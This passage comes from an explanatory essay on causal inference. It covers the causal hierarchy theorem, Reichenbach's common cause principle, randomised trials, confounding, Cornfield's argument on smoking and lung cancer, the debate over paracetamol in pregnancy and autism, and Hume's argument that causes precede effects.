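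A structural causal model determines the answers to questions at all three levels. It consists of observed variables, hidden variables with a probability for each of their possible values, and a rule for each observed variable that sets its value from the other variables. In the copying machine, with U for the hidden coin, the rules are X ← U and Y ← X. In the hidden-coin machine, they are X ← U and Y ← U. An intervention on X replaces the rule for X with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

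Write M ~₁ M′ if two models give the same answers to every question about association, M ~₂ M′ if they give the same answers about interventions, and M ~₃ M′ if they give the same answers about counterfactuals. For systems of two or more observed variables, the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved, has two parts:

- For every model M, there is a model M′ such that M ~₁ M′ but not M ~₂ M′.
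- For almost every model M, there is a model M′ such that M ~₂ M′ but not M ~₃ M′.

No system's associations, however complete, determine the results of all possible interventions on it. For each model, the proof builds a second one with the same associations but different results for some intervention. If the observed variables depend on one another, the second model can have a single hidden variable that sets them all, as the hidden coin does. If they don't, the second model contains a dependence that doesn't show up in the observations, as in the example of the four kinds of patient.

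The word "almost" applies to the part about experiments, which has exceptions such as the copying machine. Someone who has switched X on and off many times knows that Y always matches it, and so knows what Y would have done in any particular minute if X had been different. But if someone picked a model at random, using any smooth probability distribution over the possible models, the probability of picking an exception would be zero, just as a dart has zero probability of landing exactly on a line with no width.

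Most systems are more like a pair of clinics based on a construction in Emadi (2026), *The Causal Description Gap*. Each patient in both clinics has a hidden coin. In the first clinic, patients recover if their coin shows heads, whether or not they are treated. In the second, treated patients recover if their coin shows heads, and untreated patients recover if it shows tails. A trial in either clinic finds that half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. Yet treatment makes no difference to anyone in the first clinic, while in the second it determines whether each patient recovers. If a treated patient dies, he would have survived without treatment in the second clinic but would still have died in the first. His family could not learn from any number of trials which clinic he was in.

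Ibeling and Icard proved a version of the theorem about what data can verify. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some test becomes certain to accept it as data accumulate when it is true, and never has more than a fixed chance of accepting it when it is false. In this sense, we can verify that a coin is biased but not that it is exactly fair, because a coin that lands heads with probability 0.500001 would look fair in any record of ordinary length. Ibeling and Icard showed that any hypothesis strong enough to let someone derive every counterfactual from experiments is unverifiable, even if that person can run every conceivable experiment, because close to every system for which the derivation works there are others for which it fails.

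Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem does not make causal inference impossible. It applies only to people who have data from one level and no other information. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarized the same lesson as "no causes in, no causes out". A rival model can also exist without being plausible. We don't have to take the magnets under the table as seriously as the collision, but our reason has to come from something other than the record of collisions.

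The theorem also leaves open whether necessary connections exist. A regularity theorist can accept it, since what happens after someone pushes the needle is another sequence of events that the record doesn't include.

### What an assumption is worth

Emadi measures, in bits, how much information associations leave out. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a master switch controls ten relays, and each of ten lamps is connected to some of the relays. A lamp lights if the master switch and every relay connected to the lamp are on. In normal use, all the relays and lamps are on together or off together. There are 100 possible connections between a relay and a lamp, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible wiring diagrams, about a million trillion trillion, and all of them produce the same observations. Specifying the correct one takes 100 bits. If every diagram is equally likely, someone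 who has only watched the system has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of guessing the correct one, no matter how long they have watched. Turning the relays off one at a time, and watching long enough each time to see which lamps never light, would reveal the diagram in ten interventions.

Assumptions can replace interventions. Emadi calculates how many bits remain when people assume various things about a system. For ten variables, leaving out small overheads, the results are:

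| What people assume | Bits still needed to predict interventions |
|---|---|
| They know which variables directly affect which, there are no hidden common causes, and every combination of values sometimes occurs | 0 |
| No hidden common causes, every combination sometimes occurs, and variables are independent only where the causal structure makes them so, but the structure is unknown | up to 22 |
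| They know the structure, including which pairs of variables share a hidden cause, but not how that cause works | 5 in Emadi's example, one for each pair |

Knowing the structure isn't always enough, because every combination must also sometimes occur. If two switches always move together, nobody can learn what either one does alone by watching them. The assumption about independence, which statisticians call faithfulness, excludes cases like the four kinds of patient, where a real effect leaves no association.

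The 22 bits correspond to the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten variables. With two variables there are two orders, so the gap is the one bit that settles whether A affects B or B affects A. The observed frequencies of A and B aren't enough to find that bit unless people assume more about the form of the rules.

The assumption that there are no hidden common causes is extremely powerful, but it is also the one most often disputed. A false assumption can remove uncertainty just as a true one can. For example, someone who assumed that the barometer needle affects storms and that nothing affects both would conclude from the record that forcing the needle down brings a storm with a probability of exactly 0.9, which is wrong.

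More data can't correct such a mistake. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that anyone who learns only from observations faces a minimum error that doesn't shrink as the observations accumulate. Suppose two explanations fit everything observed but predict different results for half of all possible interventions. Any set of predictions must then disagree with at least one of the explanations on at least a quarter of the interventions, because no prediction can match both where they differ. If that explanation is the true one, the predictions are wrong on those interventions. People may still be lucky and favour the right explanation, but the observations can't guarantee it.

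### Does an association at least show some causal link?

An association between A and B might show that something causal connects them, even if it can't show that A causes B. Abraham's reader could hope to prove no more than this, because once chance is ruled out, the strikes support causation by A and the hidden machine equally well. But inferring "some causal link" from "not chance" requires a premise, which Reichenbach's common cause principle supplies.

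Reichenbach also specified what a common cause must do. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, an event C that explains the association between A and B satisfies four conditions:

1. P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
2. P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
3. P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
4. P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

Conditions 1 and 2 mean that once people know whether C happened, A tells them nothing more about B. Reichenbach called this screening off. In the example where pressure drops on a third of days, a storm follows 90 per cent of the drops whether the needle falls or sticks. The four conditions together imply that A and B are associated, and the size of the association is

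P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

For the barometer this is 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.168, which equals the observed 0.27 − 0.30 × 0.34.

The principle has worked well in historical linguistics. Many common English words that begin with *f* have Spanish counterparts that begin with *p*, such as *foot* and *pie*, *fish* and *pez*, and *father* and *padre*. One such pair could be a coincidence, and only a regular correspondence across the vocabulary is evidence that the two languages descend from a common ancestor, which linguists call Proto-Indo-European. The words needn't sound alike. Latin *du-* corresponds regularly to Armenian *erk-*, as in *duo* and *erku*, the words for "two".

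The principle sometimes establishes very little, though. Humans and jellyfish use the same chemical letters in their DNA because they share an ancestor from hundreds of millions of years ago. That is a causal link, but it gives no reason to expect that changing one would change the other.

Critics have attacked the principle in two ways. Some deny that a common cause always screens off its effects from each other. Cartwright imagined a factory whose process produces a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Once the process has started, the chemical and the pollutant occur together with probability 0.8, but screening off would require 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. Even if one did, the chemical and the pollutant would still have a common cause, so the example would refute only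 Reichenbach's account of how common causes behave. The most serious cases of this kind come from quantum physics.

Other critics deny that every association has a causal explanation at all. Some of their examples involve events that overlap, such as a dart's landing in the bullseye and its landing on the board. The principle, like the regularity theory, has to exclude such pairs. Sober's example of Venetian sea levels and British bread prices is harder to dismiss. He defended it in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), using these illustrative figures:

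| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.6 |

The sea level is above its average in half of the years, and so is the bread price. If the two were statistically independent, both would be above average in about a quarter of the years. Both are above average in years 5 to 8, which is half of the years, even though, by hypothesis, each rises for its own reasons.

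San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, a reassessment that borrows Sober's title, discusses several replies. Kevin Hoover thinks the figures are associated in the sample but not genuinely correlated, because no single set of probabilities describes both series. Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation is genuine and that it is a counterexample, and adds that the principle doesn't apply to quantities whose probabilities change over time. San Pedro points out that an event satisfying Reichenbach's conditions is easy to find, though he doesn't see how it could be a cause. Both quantities are above average in each of the later four years, and neither is in any of the earlier four, so "being in the later half of the period" screens off one from the other, but that event is only a date.

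Gábor Hofer-Szabó and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of correlations, one can add hidden events to the description that satisfy all four conditions. So if the principle requires only that such events can be described, no data could refute it. If it requires them to be real causes, the proof doesn't support it. San Pedro would restrict the principle to improbable coincidences. Two steadily rising quantities are bound to be high at the same time, so he thinks their correlation needs no further explanation.

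That is convincing for Venice and London, and the year-to-year changes support it. The sea level rises by 1 in six of the seven intervals and by 3 in the other. The bread price rises by 4 in three intervals and by 1 in the rest. The large rise in sea level coincides with a large rise in the bread price, but this would happen by chance three times in seven.

Associations can also arise without a steady trend. Suppose two people each toss their own coin every second, stepping north for heads and south for tails. Their positions are causally unrelated, but one commenter on the blog post *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* points out that the correlation between two such random walks can easily exceed 0.8 in size. (A correlation of 1 or −1 is perfect, and 0 means no linear association.) Each walker's position is almost the same as it was a second earlier, so walkers drift north or south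 for long stretches. A longer record doesn't remove the correlation, because longer walks have longer drifts. The correlation between their individual steps does shrink towards zero, and after a million steps it will usually be within 0.002 of it.

The post's author originally argued that any correlation too strong to be a coincidence shows that a fairly short causal chain connects the two things. After reading the comments, the author limited the claim to correlations that survive a proper analysis, including one that accounts for successive measurements that may not be independent, but admitted having no foolproof checklist for such an analysis.

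Another commenter explains the error of ignoring this by treating the sea level in each year as a separate variable. If history could run a thousand times, the sea level in year 5 and the bread price in year 5 would show no association across the runs. The association appears only when people pool the years of a single history as if they were repetitions of one experiment.

The restricted principle is plausible for ordinary events, but applying it already requires some causal knowledge. Whether observations are independent depends on whether earlier ones affect later ones and whether some lasting condition affects them all. Ten strikes on a ball count as ten independent tests only if the table and the balls are in much the same state before each strike.

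## What knowledge, added to an association, justifies a causal conclusion?

A record of the lamps is not enough to tell the copying machine from the hidden-coin machine. Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" means that some of the additional knowledge needed must be about causes.

Cartwright argues in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989) that scientists can use probabilities to measure causes, but only under certain assumptions. According to the course notes *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, she thinks the basic causal claims of science describe "capacities to make things happen, case by case". A regularity theorist can reject this view of causal claims and still accept the slogan, which is about evidence.

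She had given the reason for it in 1979. C causes E if, in every comparison between cases that are alike in E's other causes,

P(E | C, K) > P(E | not C, K)

Here K describes the state of E's other causes, leaving out any that C itself brings about. People can't make the comparison unless they know what belongs in K.

Holding every factor fixed, whether or not it is a cause, would not avoid the problem. If researchers compared smokers with non-smokers whose lungs were equally damaged, smoking could look harmless, because the comparison would hold fixed the damage that smoking does. Cartwright's own example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which in 1973 accepted 44 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. The gap largely disappeared within departments, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Splitting the applicants into roller skaters and others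 might have changed the figures again, but that change would be irrelevant because skating has no effect on admission.

The slogan doesn't require anyone to know in advance whether C causes E. The causal knowledge they need is about other things.

### Random assignment

In a trial published in 1948, the British Medical Research Council used random numbers to assign 107 tuberculosis patients to either streptomycin and bed rest or bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, against 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable to it less than 1 time in 100.

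Patients differ in age, severity of disease and many ways that no doctor knows about. None of these differences can influence a table of random numbers, so they can favour one group only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large that advantage is likely to be. Random assignment therefore balances the factors in K on average, without anyone having to list them.

Randomization still needs the causal assumption that the random numbers affect the outcome only through the drug. The streptomycin patients had injections several times a day and the others had no dummy injections, so extra attention from nurses could in principle have helped the streptomycin group. The doctors who read the X-rays did not know which group a patient was in, so knowing the group could not have influenced their readings.

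Using the results requires a further judgement. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, the statistician Dawid (2014) imagines deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache. He needs to know how long the headache is likely to last with and without aspirin. He can estimate both from a trial, but only if he regards its participants as similar to himself in everything that affects headaches and the response to aspirin.

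### Adjusting for known common causes

Where nobody has assigned a treatment at random, researchers can compare people who are alike in the factors that influence both treatment and outcome. Take the earlier case of aspirin, which doctors gave mainly to people at high risk. These invented figures for deaths within five years fit it:

| | Took aspirin | Died | Took none | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
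| High risk | 800 | 80 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Low risk | 200 | 4 (2%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

In each risk group, aspirin halves the death rate, but overall the takers die one and a half times as often as non-takers. To estimate what would happen if everyone took aspirin, researchers apply the takers' death rates to the whole population of 900 high-risk and 1,100 low-risk people, which gives 90 + 22 = 112 deaths. Applying the non-takers' rates gives 180 + 44 = 224 deaths if nobody took it.

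The calculation is correct only if risk is the one common cause of taking aspirin and dying. If people who take aspirin also smoke less, the answer is wrong. Gwern includes hormone therapy after the menopause in a list of correlations that misled people. In a large study of American nurses, women on the therapy had about 40 per cent less heart disease after adjustment, but a randomised trial in 2002 found 29 per cent more. The usual explanation is that healthier women chose the therapy, but this may explain only part of the disagreement, because much of it disappeared when Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records in 2008, following women from the time they started treatment.

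### Comparisons that nobody arranged

Circumstances sometimes divide people into groups roughly as a coin toss would. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, two companies supplied water to the same streets, often to neighbouring houses. One drew water from the Thames where the river carried London's sewage, and the other had moved its intake upstream. The physician John Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 37 among the second's. His comparison relies on the assumption that whatever decided which company supplied a house did not affect cholera in any other way.

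Researchers can also compare siblings. Siblings share parents, a home and about half of their genes, so if only one of them was exposed to a drug before birth, those shared factors can't explain a difference between them. Researchers who use this method assume that nothing that changed between the pregnancies affected both the mother's use of the drug and the child's health.

### Knowing how the cause works

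Knowledge of a mechanism, the process that leads from cause to effect, can also favour one explanation over another. People know how falling pressure could move a barometer's small needle, but they know of no process by which the needle could stir up a storm.

This kind of knowledge helps only if each step occurs in the case at hand and no other process counteracts it. Doctors knew that patients with extra heartbeats after a heart attack died more often, and that certain drugs suppressed those beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives. In a trial reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

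### Smoking and lung cancer

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Cigarette smoking had also increased, but so had motor traffic and the tarring of roads, so the rise in both smoking and lung cancer was only weak evidence that one caused the other.

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who had designed the random assignment for the streptomycin trial, began with a comparison of hospital patients, published in 1950. For each of 709 people with lung cancer in 20 London hospitals, their interviewers found a patient of the same sex and similar age with a different disease. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. Among the men with lung cancer, 168 smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 84 in the comparison group.

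An interviewer who suspected that smoking caused lung cancer might have questioned the cancer patients more closely. Doll and Hill checked for this bias using patients whom doctors had wrongly diagnosed with lung cancer. The interviewers thought these patients had the disease, but the patients' smoking habits resembled those of the comparison group.

Hospital patients are still a selected group, and the cancer patients were already ill when they described their habits. So in 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to every doctor on the British medical register, received about 40,000 usable replies, and waited to see who died of what. By 1956 the annual death rates from lung cancer among men aged 35 and over were:

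| Tobacco per day (a cigarette is about 1 gram) | Deaths per 1,000 men | Compared with non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1–14 grams | 0.47 | 7 times |
| 15–24 grams | 0.86 | 12 times |
| 25 grams or more | 1.66 | 24 times |

The statistician Ronald Fisher, who had pioneered random assignment in farming experiments, was not convinced. Nobody had assigned the doctors to smoke, so the same genes might make people want cigarettes and make them prone to cancer. In 1958 he offered some evidence that genes influence smoking. Among male German twins, 12 of 51 identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs. Fisher also pointed out that in the 1950 study the cancer patients who smoked were slightly less likely than the other smokers to say they inhaled. He was a consultant to the tobacco industry at the time, but his objection was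 legitimate, and a large sample could not answer it.

Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered it in 1959 by working out how strong the hidden factor would have to be. Suppose smoking does nothing, and a gene raises the risk of lung cancer from r to s. If a proportion p of smokers carry it and a smaller proportion q of non-smokers do, the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is

[r + p(s − r)] / [r + q(s − r)]

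Without the first r in each bracket, this would equal p/q. Adding the same positive amount to the numerator and denominator of a fraction larger than 1 brings it closer to 1, so the relative risk can't be greater than p/q. If heavy smokers have 24 times the risk of non-smokers, the gene must be at least 24 times as common among them. By similar reasoning, the gene must multiply the risk of cancer by at least 24.

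Even these minimums usually understate what Fisher's explanation requires. A gene that multiplied the risk by 100 and occurred in 1 per cent of non-smokers would have to occur in about 47 per cent of heavy smokers. His twin data suggested that genes have some influence on smoking, but that is far from evidence of such a gene.

The inequality shows that the hidden factor would have to be a dominant influence on both smoking and cancer. It doesn't rule out a factor of that strength, so people must judge whether scientists could have overlooked one. That is a causal judgement, as Cartwright would expect, but it is much easier than judging whether any hidden factor exists.

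Later research supports Cornfield's side, with a little support for Fisher's. In 2008 geneticists found a variant on chromosome 15 that is associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer, but each copy raises the risk of cancer by only about 30 per cent. In a 2017 study of Nordic twins, among identical pairs in which one twin had smoked and the other never had, the smokers had about five times the risk of lung cancer. Genes can't account for that difference, because identical twins have practically the same ones.

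### Bradford Hill's considerations

In a lecture in 1965, Bradford Hill described nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. For smoking they come out roughly as follows:

| Consideration | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Strength | Heavy smokers have about 24 times the risk |
| Consistency | 29 studies that looked back and 7 that followed people forward agreed |
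| Specificity | Weak, since smokers die more often of many diseases |
| Time order | The doctors reported their smoking before they died |
| Gradient | The death rate rises with the amount smoked |
| Plausibility | Tobacco tar produces tumours on the skin of mice |
| Coherence | Deaths rose after cigarettes became popular, in men first and later in women |
| Experiment | Risk declines among people who stop smoking |
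| Analogy | Other inhaled substances cause lung disease |

Later writers often used Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints as a scorecard, which he did not intend. He said that none of them could settle the question and that none was indispensable. His test was whether any other explanation fitted the facts as well as cause and effect.

His question explains why some considerations count for more than others. Strength matters because, by Cornfield's argument, a hidden factor must be powerful to produce a strong association. Consistency counts only if the studies could have gone wrong in different ways, since ten studies with the same flaw would also agree. Analogy is much weaker, because almost any two things are alike in some respect. Bradford Hill warned that plausibility depends on what biologists know at the time.

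### Must there be a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson went further than Bradford Hill. They argued that, to establish a causal claim in the health sciences, researchers normally need evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. The first kind of evidence guards against the mistake about extra heartbeats, where the mechanism looked convincing, and the second guards against treating an association that comes from a common cause as causal.

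Critics such as Jeremy Howick reply that doctors have often been right to accept a treatment without knowing how it worked. People took aspirin for over 70 years before John Vane explained its main action in 1971. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate among mothers fell from about 11 per cent in 1846 to about 1 per cent in 1848. Many of his colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because it fitted no mechanism they recognised, and women died as a result.

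Defenders of the thesis answer that people need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not evidence of its details, and that a good randomised trial could provide this. The thesis is then much easier to accept, but it requires little more than evidence that the association is causal. It is worth keeping as a claim about practice, where a known mechanism is valuable when the comparisons are weak and much less important when a large, well-run trial has already excluded other explanations.

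### Paracetamol and autism

Pregnant women commonly take paracetamol (acetaminophen or Tylenol in the US) for pain and fever. Its use in pregnancy is weakly associated with autism in the child. Reviews pooling earlier studies found that children exposed to it before birth had about 1.19 times the usual risk of an autism diagnosis, according to D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues (2026), in *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment*.

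In 2024 Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues published a study of 2.48 million children born in Sweden. Across the whole population, the rate of autism diagnoses was 1.05 times as high among children whose mothers had used paracetamol during pregnancy. When they compared siblings of whom only one had been exposed, the ratio was 0.98, with an uncertainty range of 0.93 to 1.04.

Cornfield's argument makes the disappearance unsurprising. A factor that doubled the risk of autism, and was present in 26 per cent of the mothers who took the drug and 20 per cent of those who didn't, would by itself produce the ratio of 1.05. D'Antonio and colleagues suggest maternal illness, fever and inherited traits as possible factors.

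In September 2025 the US government nevertheless publicised the association as a danger. President Trump repeatedly said "Don't take Tylenol", as Fierce Pharma's *FDA to tweak Tylenol safety label* reports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to change the drug's label, but acknowledged in its announcement that "a causal relationship has not been established".

Reviews since then have mostly gone against the warning. One in November 2025 examined nine earlier reviews, and CIDRAP's *Tylenol use in pregnancy not tied to autism, ADHD, review shows* reports that the reviewers had low confidence in two of them and critically low confidence in the other seven. In January 2026 D'Antonio and colleagues pooled the sibling comparisons and found an odds ratio of 0.98 for autism. This adds less than it seems to, because they pooled only two studies and the Swedish one carried 97 per cent of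 the weight. In September 2026 researchers reviewed seven pooled analyses covering more than 3 million people. WSOC TV's *New review finds no link between Tylenol, autism or ADHD* (2026) reports that the associations approached zero in the better studies, though Dolan (2026), in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link*, notes that small associations remained in some analyses.

Sibling comparisons have weaknesses of their own. Swedish records showed that about 7.5 per cent of mothers had used paracetamol, whereas other studies put the figure near 50 per cent. A commentary, *Paracetamol in Pregnancy*, mentions this and answers a separate worry about statistical power by noting that more than 31,000 children remained in the comparison. But a large sample doesn't correct inaccurate records, and if many of the supposedly unexposed siblings had been exposed, any real difference would look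 smaller. Comparing siblings may also remove part of a real effect if the drug acts through something that siblings share. Another commentary of the same name lists a Norwegian study from 2013 in which children exposed for 28 days or more had poorer motor and communication skills than their unexposed siblings.

The assumption that nothing relevant changes between pregnancies failed in a study of 2 million births in Taiwan. The sibling comparison found no association overall. But epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) reports that exposed children had 1.75 times the autism rate of their unexposed siblings when only the older sibling was exposed, and 0.74 times the rate when only the younger was.

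A drug is unlikely to harm first children and protect second ones. Suppose instead that the drug multiplies the rate by d, and that being the older child multiplies it by k for some unrelated reason. Then d × k = 1.75 and d / k = 0.74, which gives k = 1.54 and d = 1.14. The uncertainty range for d is about 0.9 to 1.4, which is compatible with no effect. For attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the two ratios were 1.33 and 0.75, d is 1.00. This rough calculation assumes that k is the same in both groups of families.

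In *Why Tylenol Is (Still) Fine to Take During Pregnancy*, the economist Emily Oster speculates instead that mothers whose first child has a diagnosis may avoid the drug in their next pregnancy. This would explain the 1.75, but it fits the 0.74 badly. Mothers who took the drug only in the later pregnancy would tend to be those whose first child had no diagnosis, which should make the exposed younger child look worse by comparison. Oster also notes that the split ran the other way in the Swedish data.

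A Hong Kong study published in June 2026 again found practically no difference between siblings. PsyPost's *Taking acetaminophen during pregnancy isn't linked to autism or ADHD* gives the ratios as 1.00 for autism and 1.01 for ADHD. Gotkine and Sohrabi (2026) report in *Study Reveals No Link Between Prenatal Acetaminophen and Autism or ADHD* that use before pregnancy was also associated with autism. A drug taken before conception could hardly have reached the fetus, so this association points to something about the mothers.

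D'Antonio and colleagues describe several possible mechanisms. Paracetamol crosses the placenta, and it might disturb hormones or damage cells through one of its breakdown products. But most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from animals and laboratory dishes. Unlike in the case of smoking, the association weakens as the comparisons improve. The evidence makes it unlikely that ordinary use causes autism, but there is more doubt about very prolonged use, which few of the studies measured well.

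### Where did the first causal premise come from?

Each of these methods relies on a causal premise. Snow's argument relied on one about how houses got their water supply, and the streptomycin trial relied on one about what random numbers can affect. If those premises rest on earlier causal conclusions, and those on still earlier ones, it is hard to see how anyone reached the first causal conclusion.

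The regress is less vicious than it looks, because the premises are often much easier to accept than the conclusions. For example, we can be surer that a table of random numbers does not cure tuberculosis than that streptomycin does. A method can also give the right answer when its premise is true, even if its user has never thought about the premise. But people who want to defend their conclusions still need reasons for believing the premise.

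Intuition would stop the regress if people could directly grasp that one thing produces another, but as Abraham's case showed, nobody can independently check such a faculty. Perception is a more modest starting point, but causal impressions like those in Michotte's displays arise from only a few kinds of movement and can be false.

Action gives people much stronger grounds for a causal conclusion. A baby who shakes a rattle hears a noise, and when she stops, the noise stops. Her whims are usually unrelated to anything else that might make the rattle sound, so they work like random assignment in a trial, even if she doesn't know this. Philosophers such as Peter Menzies and Huw Price have tried to explain the idea of causation itself through the experience of acting. Dawid also takes causal claims to be about what would happen if someone manipulated a system from outside.

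Action can also mislead. Someone who takes a tablet whenever a cold is at its worst will usually feel better soon afterwards, whatever is in the tablet. The severity of the cold prompted them to take the tablet and also made improvement likely. To discover this, they have to take the tablet at different times or compare their recovery with that of people who took nothing, and both methods rely on other beliefs about colds.

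In gradual correction, people start with rough causal beliefs, use them to make comparisons, and then revise the ones that led to bad predictions. Early makers of thermometers relied on people's unreliable sense of hot and cold, and their instruments later showed where that sense was wrong. For their 1950 study, Doll and Hill chose a comparison group of patients with other diseases, assuming that smoking had little to do with those diseases. Later research showed that smoking causes several of them, so the comparison group had contained too many smokers and the study had understated the danger of smoking. Researchers corrected the assumption using methods that the earlier study had helped to establish.

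This process relies on induction throughout, so describing it does not answer a sceptic about induction. It is a better reply to someone who accepts induction but insists that causal knowledge must begin with an intuition. The first beliefs may well have been instinctive, but they did not have to be reliable, because people could act on them and find out which ones failed.

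## Can time order or dependence show which event is the cause?

An association has no direction. Barometer falls and storms occur together more often than they would if unrelated, and this excess is the same whichever one starts from. Snow could take the direction for granted, since a cholera death does not determine which company supplies a house with water. The direction is less clear for smoking and lung cancer. Fisher suggested in 1958 that the early stages of lung cancer might irritate the lungs for years and make people want the comfort of a cigarette, in which case the cancer would cause the smoking. To settle such questions, people look at which event came first, or at whether one would change if the other did.

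### Hume's argument that causes come first

Hume held that a cause always comes before its effect. He thought that most experience supports this, but he also gave a short argument for it in the *Treatise* (1.3.2), which many commentators have dismissed as confused. Palmer (2023), in *Hume on the Temporal Priority of Cause Over Effect*, sets it out in 15 steps and defends it as valid. In brief:

1. Suppose that at least one cause could be simultaneous with its effect.
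2. Every complete cause acts as soon as it can.
3. If one cause could be simultaneous with its effect, they all could.
4. So every cause is in fact simultaneous with its effect.
5. But people observe causes that come before their effects.
6. So no cause could be simultaneous with its effect.
7. No cause could come after its effect.
8. So every cause comes before its effect.

Step 2 is a version of Hume's eighth rule, that something which exists for a time in its complete state without producing an effect is not the sole cause of that effect. Barry Stroud thought this rule contradicts Hume's conclusion, because it seems to forbid any delay. Palmer follows a 2003 reading by Todd Ryan that removes the contradiction. On this reading, a cause that acts as soon as it can may still produce its effect only at the next moment, if no earlier effect is possible.

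Palmer is right that the argument is valid, but its premises are open to doubt. Ryan defends step 3 by claiming that all causes have the same standing. Melamedoff (2024), in *Modal Metaphysics and the Priority of Causes in Hume's Treatise*, objects that many philosophers would have denied this. The medieval theologian Bonaventure, for example, thought that light acts instantly and machines do not. Melamedoff finds a better defence in Hume's theory of the imagination. Hume thinks that people can imagine any objects in any mutually consistent relations of time and causation, and that whatever people can imagine is possible.

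This defence makes "could" in step 3 mean that people can imagine something without contradiction, but step 2 is plausible only if "can" refers to what nature allows. Gunpowder explodes as soon as conditions permit, even though people can imagine it exploding earlier. If the meaning changes between the two steps, step 4 does not follow.

Melamedoff finds a related flaw later in the argument. Hume says that if all causes were simultaneous with their effects, everything would exist at once and time would disappear. That follows only if everything that begins to exist has a cause, since otherwise a new chain of events could start from nothing at each moment. But Hume says that an uncaused beginning is imaginable, so he can't claim to have shown that simultaneous causation is absolutely impossible. Palmer's version doesn't need this premise, because step 5 appeals to what people observe. But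 an opponent can reply that what people observe before an effect is only part of its cause. For example, someone sees a match strike the box before the flame appears, but the cause may not be complete until the tip is hot enough. Palmer accepts that the argument would fail in that case, and answers that Hume thought people do observe complete causes. Hume probably did think so, but that gives an opponent no reason to agree.

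Hume told unconvinced readers that the matter was "of no great importance". For finding causes, he was nearly right, because people who use time order as evidence need only step 7, which he doesn't argue for.

### What time order rules out

If no cause comes after its effect, storms do not cause the earlier falls in the needle, which eliminates one of the five explanations of the association. The falls might still cause the storms, and air pressure might still cause both. In fact, the needle falls first only because it responds to pressure faster than the weather does.

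Time order is useful mainly because it narrows down the possible causes. Kleinberg, in *An Introduction to Time and Causality*, points out that people with food poisoning think about what they ate shortly beforehand, not what they ate afterwards or a month ago. To know how far back to look, they must already have some idea of how fast food poisoning works. Time order can also make an unrelated event look like the cause. A pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing just before the lights change will naturally think the button changed them, even if it is disconnected.

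Because people anticipate events, an effect can come before the event that seems to explain it. Sales of sun cream go up before a heatwave because people have read the forecast. Neither event causes the other; the weather conditions that forecasters observed lead to both. Similarly, people who have just given up smoking sometimes have a higher death rate than those who carry on, because many of them gave up when they began to feel ill. In the records, quitting comes before death, but the illness came before both.

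As that example shows, an event's recorded date may not be the date it began. Kleinberg describes glucose monitors that people with diabetes wear. The monitors measure glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose by 5 to 15 minutes. A rise in blood glucose that began before an insulin injection may therefore show up after it, and someone who trusted the timestamps could conclude that insulin raises glucose, when in fact it lowers glucose. Records can also be too infrequent to show the order of events. If economists measure national income and inflation once a year, and each can affect the other within a few months, the figures won't show which changed first.

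### Could a cause come after its effect?

In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett asked whether the idea of affecting the past is contradictory. In his example, a father hears on the radio that his son's ship sank two hours ago, and prays that his son was among the survivors. An objector says that the son has either drowned or not, so the prayer is either useless or unnecessary.

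Dummett points out that the same reasoning would show that going to a shelter during an air raid is pointless, since you will either be killed or not. But even if you are going to survive, the reason may be that you will go to the shelter. If this reply works for a future outcome, the father can make it too.

Dummett then imagines a tribe whose young men travel for two days to a lion hunt, hunt for two days and travel back for two. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt ends after the fourth. The chief says experience supports this, because whenever a chief stopped after four days, the young men turned out to have been cowards.

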